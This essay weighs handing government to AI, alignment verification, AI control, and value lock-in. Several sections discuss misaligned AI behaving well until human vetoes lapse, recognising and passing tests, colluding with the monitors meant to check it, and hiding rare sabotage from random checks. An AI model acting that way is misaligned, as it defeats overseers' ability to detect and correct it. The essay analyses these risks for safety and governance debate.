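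- *President Claude.* An AI, here named after Anthropic's model, would hold the highest office. Courts and legislatures could carry on, and might still be able to dismiss it.
- *Parliament of Angels.* Many benevolent AIs would govern together, so no single one could rule alone.
- *Night Watchman.* Philosophers use this name for a state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does nothing else. An AI of this kind might have overwhelming power but use it only to keep the peace, for example by stopping anyone from releasing an engineered virus.
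- *God.* People would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

Teslo thinks Alexander favours the last of these. The arrangements differ in how much the machine decides and in whether anyone can overrule it. A machine acting as a night watchman would decide far less than one acting as a president, but people might be able to dismiss only the president.

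Even the mildest arrangement requires a great deal of trust. Turkey's generals decided for themselves when the principles were in danger, and they presented each intervention as a rescue. An AI strong enough to remove any government would also be strong enough to reinterpret its own job, so limits on its power would hold only if its goals included respecting them.

### Government as a service

Supporters of handover can argue that government is a service, and that machines may take it over as they take over other services. Software already times traffic lights, and nobody feels less free because of it. If an AI could run hospitals and judge criminal cases better than officials do, insisting on human government would cause avoidable deaths and wrongful convictions. Most people would also lose very little personal influence in a handover, since one vote among 100 million almost never decides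 an election.

The comparison with traffic lights overlooks that a city chooses what it wants from the software and can replace it with a competitor's. Under the "God" arrangement, the machine would have no competitor and would decide what people should have.

Governments also have to choose between people who want different things. Citizens disagree about abortion and how much to tax the rich, and a more intelligent ruler would not find a correct answer that everyone had overlooked. It might find better compromises than a parliament. But if it had to ask people what they wanted and then act on their answers, they would still be making the main decisions.

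### Carrying out a transfer

Teslo found it hard to get a concrete account of what handover would look like in practice. She considers the most concrete one to be *AI 2040*, a proposal by several prominent members of the AI safety community. Any such plan has to cover the transition from a world where people can switch the machines off to one where they can't.

A cautious transfer could begin with machines that only advise. Officials would then let them act but keep a veto, and after some years the veto would lapse. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the machines are secretly misaligned. If people had an 80 per cent chance of noticing this while they could still stop them, a trial period would cut the chance of disaster to 2 per cent. However, misaligned machines that understood the plan would have a reason to behave well until the veto lapsed, so the chance of noticing in time might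 be close to zero.

People could avoid this danger by keeping a permanent veto. A supporter of handover might answer that this would let a future dictator seize control of the machines, or let a frightened majority dismiss machines that were ruling well. Those are real drawbacks. But people who can take the power back whenever they like have not really handed it over, and if they give up the veto, they can't undo the handover if it turns out to be a mistake.

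### Self-determination and consent

Teslo objects that even if the handover went well, people would be well cared for but would no longer direct their civilisation. She can't see what democracy would mean under that arrangement, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another.

Consent depends partly on procedure, but even a worldwide referendum might not secure it. If 60 per cent voted for a handover, the other 40 per cent would be bound by it permanently, whereas an election binds a minority only until the next one. People born after the vote would have no say.

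Handing control to machines would raise a problem of self-determination even if everyone agreed to it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person should not be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all of it. Anti-colonial movements raised a similar point about whole countries. Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence, used the motto that his people preferred self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity.

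These comparisons don't settle the matter, because slave owners and colonial governors ruled for their own benefit. An aligned AI might leave people free to choose their work, religion and spouse, and protect those choices better than many governments do now. Someone living under a dictatorship could gain a great deal of personal freedom from a handover. But everyone would lose a share in deciding humanity's future, and people disagree about how much that is worth.

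### The silent consensus

Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, criticised the idea in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. He said the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people accept this because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. OpenAI published an adapted version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

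Ball had given his main reason in August in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), the essay that launched his team's blog. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he worries that rulers who no longer need soldiers, officials or taxpayers could ignore their people. Citizens might keep their elections and written rights but have no means of enforcing them. Ball uses James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for such protections.

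He was writing about governments and companies that no longer need people, but the point applies at least as strongly to a handover. A charter guaranteeing human rights under AI rule would protect people only as far as the AI was willing to follow it. Ball would instead preserve a balance in which no small group of actors can dominate the rest. He also wants every high-stakes AI action that affects bystanders' safety or property to be traceable to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation.

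Ball offers the job market as evidence that displacement is not inevitable. He said that someone who held the consensus view five or ten years ago would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment than it has. This shows that people who held that view were wrong about how fast AI would displace workers, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI eventually will, because in the model that Kulveit and colleagues describe, wages also hold up well until the last tasks are close to automation. Ball accepts that he could be wrong. He said that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" may have to go.

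An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" thinks that kind of competition is already under way. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his remark that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that organisations which bet on AI have done best, and end up giving more and more of themselves to it. The advantage doesn't have to be large to matter. If relying on AI for most decisions raised a company's growth from 5 to 10 per cent a year, after fifty years it would be about ten times the size of a rival that started at the same size and kept people in charge.

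### What the companies say

Several leaders of American AI companies have publicly opposed handover. Altman said on 18 November that he and Brockman agree it would be a "terrible idea", though they differ on the risks and safeguards. He warned that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, promises a "humanist superintelligence" that serves people (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*). Meta's Alexandr Wang has also warned against handing society over. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, is an exception. In 2015 he feared that humans would end up as the machines' pets, but Parekh describes him as now resigned to it.

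Altman and Brockman's statement of 30 November, which proposed limits on superintelligence relative to people, says that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and lists individual agency, freedom and humanity's control over its own future as things to preserve. But OpenAI also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes called the proposed limits a fancy way of saying that there are none. His criticism is fair if companies can loosen the limits whenever they become inconvenient, but it would be unfair if a company that couldn't show its safeguards were adequate actually had to stop.

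Anthropic's position was the most disputed. On 25 November, a week after the company's shares began trading, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that executives at other companies were resisting a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". He wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination (quoted in Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI*, reported that Amodei also accused rival chief executives of relying on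 slogans, and that Suleyman agreed with him.

Amodei distinguishes governing from doing particular tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that he thinks letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole piece of software is clearly desirable in many cases. He would consider slowing or stopping some uses to protect jobs or to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI by itself.

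Some people don't believe Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Parekh calls his position ambiguous because he once said the closest picture of a good future was the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels where benevolent AIs called Minds run everything and humans live well in their care. Parekh also mentions that another Anthropic co-founder, Tom Brown, spoke of a "handoff" in a 2025 interview. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

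Amodei's denial is probably sincere. Liking a novel is poor evidence of a plan, and Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, found that the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to a counterexample was a slide in a 2023 presentation about the company's safety policy, and he doubts that Amodei wrote it.

However, the distinction between governing and doing tasks may break down in practice. AI could handle every case in a ministry, draft every rule and write the briefings the minister relies on. Each of these is only a task, and the minister would still sign everything, but it would be odd to say that the minister was in charge. Anthropic and its rivals can oppose handing over government and still sell the systems that bring this about.

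### What Americans think

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans, chosen to represent the country's adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) summarises the answers.

| Respondents who | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
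| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

With a random sample of 2,000, chance would rarely move a result by more than about two percentage points, so it doesn't explain these majorities. Other pollsters found similar attitudes. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten people wanted AI kept under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival.

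The exact percentages are less informative because they depend on how pollsters word the question. In the Blue Rose poll, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, but only 59 per cent rejected a world run by superintelligent AI, though the two questions are nearly the same. A majority would also press the button to stop AI, whereas CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow its development but not stop it. Someone who would choose "slow down" might still press a stop button if the only alternative were to continue at full speed.

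Teslo reads the results as a rejection of AI "gone right", since the questions described hopeful futures rather than catastrophes. That reading depends on whether respondents accepted the premise. Alexander would hand over power only to an AI that people were convinced was fully aligned. Respondents answering a poll in a few minutes may not believe this could happen, and so may be rejecting the risk more than the outcome.

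Given the poll, nobody could honestly claim that Americans consent to a handover today. But a poll can't establish whether AI rule would be good or bad for them, or what they would think after twenty years of good advice from machines. It also covers a country with only about 4 per cent of the world's people. The large majority against legal rights for AI is also a problem for Salib and Goldstein, whose plan for peace requires those rights.

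### Whether anyone could verify alignment

A handover would be reasonable only if people had very good reason to trust the machine, and testing its behaviour may not provide it. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned AI passes every test, while a misaligned AI has a one in ten chance of failing each one. After fifty passes in a row, the chance that the AI is misaligned falls from 50 per cent to about half a per cent.

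Now suppose that one in five misaligned AIs can recognise a test and passes every time. The chance that a machine is misaligned then never falls below one in six, however many tests it passes, because the tests can't distinguish these AIs from aligned ones. Nor could any test reproduce the situation that matters most, in which nobody can correct the machine any longer, so the only way to find out how it would behave then is to hand over power.

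Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can also check that reasoning for signs of deceit. Brockman acknowledged in November that more powerful systems increasingly do complex work without writing much down, and that OpenAI will have to develop new ways of monitoring them, according to InternetUA's *Небезпечна ідея. Сем Альтман виступив проти передавання контролю над майбутнім штучному інтелекту* (2026). Checking written reasoning may therefore be less useful for more powerful systems, which are the ones people would most need to check.

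Anyone proposing a handover also has to choose what "aligned" means. An AI that faithfully pursues whatever its makers want is aligned in one sense, but giving it control of the world would give control to the company that made it. A handover would need a machine whose goals were good for everyone, and people would have to agree on what that meant before anyone could test for it. Those goals would also have to stay good as the machine improved itself, possibly for as long as civilisation lasts.

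Supporters can fairly reply that human rule is dangerous too. If the chance of humanity destroying itself is 0.1 per cent a year, it adds up to about 10 per cent over a century. A handover with a 2 per cent chance of disaster would then be safer, provided the AI removed the danger of humanity destroying itself. But waiting ten years would add only about one percentage point of risk, so it would be worthwhile if researchers could lower the risk of the handover by more than that in the meantime. This seems likely while verification methods are still so immature.

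### Whether people could keep control

Opponents of handover need to explain how people could control something much more intelligent than themselves. People do control experts in some sense. Patients can dismiss their surgeons, and governments appoint central bankers whose models few ministers could follow. This works largely because patients can consult another surgeon, and because surgeons need patients and think at about the same speed as everyone else.

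The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed using AI to monitor and control AI, while keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones so that no misaligned system becomes strong enough to endanger the world. Three monitors that each miss one dangerous action in ten would all miss the same action only one time in a thousand if their mistakes were independent, but they might still miss one in ten if they were copies of one model with the same blind spot. They would miss far more if they colluded with the system they were supposed to monitor.

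Machines may also make decisions faster than people can check them. If an AI makes a million decisions a day and a person can review a hundred, checking them all would take 10,000 people. One person who checks a random hundred has a 63 per cent chance of catching a fault that affects 1 per cent of decisions, but only a one in 10,000 chance of catching a single disastrous decision. People can probably supervise a very capable machine's everyday conduct through random checks. Rare, well-hidden sabotage is much harder to prevent, and a single act might be enough to cause a disaster.

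### Not building it

Mowshowitz thinks that none of the companies has a workable answer. The only alternative to handover he knows of that is "not at least as doomed or cursed" is to avoid building superintelligent AI. Every other alternative he has seen either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. In his view, most companies know that a handover would be deeply unwanted. They talk about doing something democratic and hope that somebody, perhaps with the help of wiser AIs, will work out the details.

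Barak's proposal is probably the best reply, because it says what people would do to stay in charge. Barak also agrees that the present course would fail and that people would quickly lose control. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but describes it as improving existing methods bit by bit and hoping for the best. The proposal would work only with a limit on the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

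That is a serious weakness, but Mowshowitz's own plan shares it. A refusal to build superintelligence also has to be enforced against every company and state that might want to build it, and it can fail in any year. There is also a middle option, which is to build machines that are only somewhat better than people, and only in some fields. People, helped by trusted AI, might still be able to supervise them. Both plans therefore need an enforceable limit on capability, but they differ over how high it should be and whether it should ever rise.

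Alexander would also rather see AI development limited than have a race. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, and objects mainly to campaigns focused on getting individual companies to stop by themselves. Someone can therefore think handover is the best use of an aligned superintelligence and still want the world to wait before building one. If nobody can enforce a limit, people may have to choose between a handover they can't verify and a contest for control that they would probably lose.

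## Fixing or leaving open the values of the far future

The winner of a contest for control might be able to keep the world as they wanted it for a very long time, and so might a machine that people had put in charge. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that human-level AI would make this feasible. They think people could use it to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

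They define a feature of civilisation as locked in at some point if its long-run outcome was really uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. A locked-in civilisation can therefore keep changing. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a group that researches the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of the United States or China becoming the dominant power after superintelligence. Either country's government might change a great deal over the centuries, but which country won could still affect how good the distant future was.

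### Why human institutions drift

Francis of Assisi wanted his friars to own nothing and never handle money. In a testament he dictated shortly before his death in 1226, he forbade them to add interpretations to his rule. Four years later Pope Gregory IX decided that the testament was not binding, and that outsiders could hold money and spend it on the friars' needs.

Other institutions drift for similar reasons. Once the founder dies, nobody can ask what the founder meant. Successors have their own aims and must apply old words to cases the founder never considered. Sometimes they reject the founder outright, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he denounced Stalin within three years of Stalin's death.

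Software doesn't age, and people can copy it exactly. Forethought imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. There would have been no Khrushchev. A group that dominated the world could preserve a constitution in much the same way:

1. Train an AI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
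2. Let this AI run the country, or build all police and military machines to obey the constitution and to look for attempts to build disloyal ones.
3. Store copies of the AI in several places.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the working versions have kept its goals as they learned.

The last step deals with reinterpretation. Judges now argue over what the framers of the American constitution meant, but these rulers could ask the original AI. Forethought compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton.

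### Storing a goal without errors

Keeping a goal intact is partly a matter of correcting errors. As an illustration, suppose engineers store five copies of a goal, and each has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in any year, independently of the others. Once a year the engineers compare the copies, accept the version that most of them share, and replace the rest. This majority vote can fail only if at least three copies go wrong in the same year. The probability of that is

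10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵,

or about 1 in 100,000. A single copy would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century, while the five together have a 99.9 per cent chance.

If nobody replaced the corrupted copies, each copy would have a 50 per cent chance of being corrupted after 69 years, and the vote would be no better than tossing a coin. Even with repairs, a vote among five copies would almost certainly fail at some point in a million years. With fifteen copies, the chance of failure falls to about 1 in 1.7 trillion a year, and the goal has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of lasting a billion years.

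The example exaggerates the risk in one way, because three corrupted copies would usually differ from one another, and the engineers would notice that no version had a majority. But it leaves out more serious dangers. If a flaw in the copies' shared design had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of corrupting them all at once, that would be a hundred times the risk of a failed vote with five copies, and adding more copies would not reduce it. An intruder could also alter the program that compares the copies. Engineers could give the copies different designs so that they shared fewer flaws, but this would make it harder to establish that they all had the same goal.

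Error correction also cannot fix a goal that was wrong from the start. If the makers trained the AI to pursue something slightly different from what they meant, error correction would preserve that goal just as long as the intended one.

### Holding power for ever

Storing a goal perfectly is not enough if somebody can overthrow the institution that pursues it. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes, 2021), Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and could point only to informal notes by Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote the fuller paper with Finnveden and Shulman.

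History seems to support the sceptics, since civilisation has always been in flux. Forethought replies by comparing civilisation to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows only that past upheaval is compatible with a stable future, so the case for lasting stability depends on whether the causes of upheaval will disappear. Forethought thinks many of them will. New technology would stop upsetting the political order once people had invented nearly everything that can be invented. A single world power would have no foreign rivals, and AI advisers would help it avoid many mistakes. Even without such a power, star systems might be so much easier to defend than to conquer that whoever settled them first would keep them.

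Other civilisations would still threaten a lock-in that survived everything else. In the model by Hanson and colleagues, humanity might meet another civilisation 200 million to 2 billion years from now, so the lock-in might not last for trillions of years.

Rulers wouldn't need all these advantages at the start. Forethought describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government that is secure for ten years uses the time to make itself secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. A government with a 10 per cent chance of losing power at each stage would have a 35 per cent chance of completing ten stages, which would take more than 10,000 years. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved at every stage, the government would have an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

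### Extrapolating what people want

If values might last that long, it matters a great deal whose they are. Yudkowsky (2004) gave an early answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He wanted the first superintelligence to act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together, and were more like the people we wish we were.

He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions but wouldn't get him the diamond. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that this will protect other people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. A machine that understood all this would conclude that Fred, on reflection, doesn't want Steve dead.

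The machine would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent, so this isn't the same as a majority vote. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the machine should stop visibly and safely. If it found that people wouldn't want their extrapolated wishes put into effect, it should replace itself with something they did want, or shut down.

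Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete before he published it. He realised that he had confused a method for asking humanity what it wants with a description of a pleasant place to live, and that he should propose only the method. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems: the machine would be extremely hard to build, and human values may not converge. The second would remain even if engineers solved the first. If a devout believer and an atheist would still disagree after unlimited thought, the machine could act only on whatever they had in common, such as a wish not to be killed.

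The plan was also meant to give programmers no more influence than anyone else. But Yudkowsky acknowledged that different starting definitions of what people "would want" might lead to different final answers. The programmers would then decide much of the outcome by choosing the definition. The result would also be hard for people alive now to check, because it might depend on thoughts they hadn't yet had.

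### A long reflection

*What is existential security* quotes a three-phase strategy from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Humanity would first reach a state where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. People themselves would then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best, which Ord calls the long reflection, and only afterwards set about achieving it. *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* similarly favours handing the future to a good process. It argues that once nobody can destroy the world tomorrow, humanity can take as much time as it needs before committing itself.

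The first phase may be hard to reach. Safety from AI might require either an aligned superintelligence or a worldwide ban, and either could settle important questions before the reflection begins. Somebody would also have to stop people from settling other stars or redesigning their own minds in the meantime. Hanson has objected that this would require something close to a world government, which might find reasons never to let the reflection end.

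Stefan Torges, writing for Forethought in November 2026, gave a reason for the reflection to be long even though a superintelligence might get through centuries of moral philosophy in an afternoon: "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." This seems right to the extent that people change their values through experiences such as raising a child or living on the same street as former enemies. A machine could predict how they would change, but they would have no particular reason to accept the prediction.

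### How narrow the target is

Both proposals put off large decisions, which is worthwhile only if people could otherwise make a serious mistake. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, thinks they easily could. He puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent, but expects a future in which it survives to be less than a tenth as good as it could be. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 per cent, making the future ideal whenever humanity survives would add 36 times as much value as removing the risk to survival.

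MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a world of a hundred billion people who are all wonderfully happy, free and at peace. Even that world might have lost most of its possible value. It might mistreat digital minds, which would matter if they have moral status, or contain far too few people, if additional happy lives make the world better. A world of blissful beings with no friends and no knowledge would be close to ideal if only pleasure matters, but close to worthless if friendship and knowledge matter too.

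They use a toy model to show how one flaw could do so much damage. In the model, the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48, and only 1.5 per cent of futures are worth at least half that.

The result depends on multiplying the factors. If the value of a future were the average of the factors instead, about 69 per cent of futures would be at least half as good as the one-in-a-thousand future. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that severe pain or depression can spoil a life in which everything else is going well, which supports multiplication. But most people don't think one grave injustice makes a very good world almost worthless.

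They also accept that, if the target really is narrow, people should hope for a 60 per cent chance of a near-ideal future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction rather than the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. Many readers will find this hard to believe, and they add that it could still be wrong to take the gamble. The argument has much less force on the person-affecting view, since much of the lost value would belong to people who would otherwise never exist.

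In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argued that permanently fixing today's best guesses would risk preserving errors that nobody can yet see. He would aim for what he calls viatopia rather than a particular utopia. In viatopia, catastrophe is unlikely, many moral views flourish and people can still choose among many futures.

### Hanson's and Carlsmith's challenges

Hanson doubts that AI creates a special problem about values. Values have always drifted from one generation to the next, and he expects this to continue with or without AI. Someone who fears machines because their values will differ from ours should therefore fear distant human descendants too. If each generation kept 95 per cent of its parents' values, about a third of today's would be left after 20 generations, and less than 1 per cent after 100.

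This is a good reply to anyone whose only objection is that the machines would be different. But human descendants start with human emotions and learn from people who care about them, whereas a machine's values could start almost anywhere. Slow drift also gives each generation time to argue about what is changing, and it doesn't require anyone to be killed. Hanson's argument also extrapolates from a history in which nobody could stop the drift, but AI could stop it if Finnveden and colleagues are right.

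People judge past changes in values by the values those changes gave them, so even random drift in values would look like progress to the latest generation. Drift may look attractive because it led to the abolition of slavery. There is better reason to call abolition progress, since enslaved people wanted it at the time, but that doesn't mean the next change will be an improvement.

Yudkowsky argues that a very powerful machine whose values differed slightly from ours could produce a future we would consider worthless. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith points out that people's values differ from one another's too. If small differences are disastrous once someone has enough power, it is hard to see why anybody should trust another human with that power, even one who had reflected for a long time. If they aren't disastrous, a machine with roughly human values might also be good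 enough. Forethought similarly argues that anyone who thinks they can judge an AI takeover to be bad for the distant future should also be willing to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

Humans are probably still safer than an unknown machine. Nearly everyone dislikes pain and wants friends, and a machine might do neither. Those shared tastes offer less protection against someone with absolute power, and Forethought notes that the people likely to become dictators are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic. Differences in values also matter less when people share power. If one group wants cathedrals and another wants forests, each can have its own planets, but a single ruler could fill them all with cathedrals. Carlsmith's argument is therefore a strong reason not to give all power to one person, company or machine, and a weaker reason to think AI is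 no worse than people.

### Comparing lock-in with drift

Suppose a civilisation's ruling values are either good or bad. To use invented numbers, in each century good values have a 10 per cent chance of turning bad and bad values have a 20 per cent chance of turning good. If the values are left to drift, they will be good two thirds of the time in the long run. Locking in the present values is better than drift on average only if they are more than two thirds likely to be good.

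It would be better still to make bad values easier to escape than good ones. If the chance of turning bad fell to 5 per cent and the chance of turning good rose to 40 per cent, the civilisation would have good values 89 per cent of the time. Locking in today's values would then make sense only if we were almost 90 per cent confident that they are good. Few people could justify that much confidence, because many societies were just as sure that slavery was acceptable.

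### What a revisable arrangement would need

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years. The limit could also be an amount of computation, since fast machines might experience a great deal in 20 years. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, and the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the new terms took effect four years after that.

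Expiry dates suit grants of power better than prohibitions. If a machine's authority to govern lapsed because nobody could agree on renewing it, people would be back in charge, but letting a ban on engineered viruses lapse the same way would put everyone in danger.

Renewal would be a formality if voters couldn't refuse it. Rulers who can design minds could design citizens who approve of their rule, and Forethought thinks a future dictatorship would probably do this. People would therefore need to limit how far anyone could create or copy minds to win votes. They would also need to keep enough practical power to switch the machines off if a vote went against the machines.

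People who want to leave the values of the far future open would have to postpone anything that nobody could undo. Forethought estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light, and nobody could catch them once they had left. A companion essay suggests a legal clause that would require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system.

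The hardest part of leaving values open is probably deciding how the rules for changing them can themselves be changed. If a change needs almost everyone's consent, early mistakes become permanent. Yudkowsky noticed that a requirement to compromise is nearly impossible to remove if removing it also requires compromise. If a bare majority is enough, a tyrant could win one election and abolish revision. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids amendments that would give up democracy or human dignity, but lets the German people freely adopt a new constitution in its place. Keeping the future open would similarly require people to entrench at least a rule against abolishing revision.

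That rule could also fail. As with a ban on superintelligence, even a small yearly risk of failure adds up unless it keeps falling. If the risk didn't keep falling, people who reflected for ever would almost certainly lose the choice to someone less patient, so they would eventually have to settle some questions while they still could.
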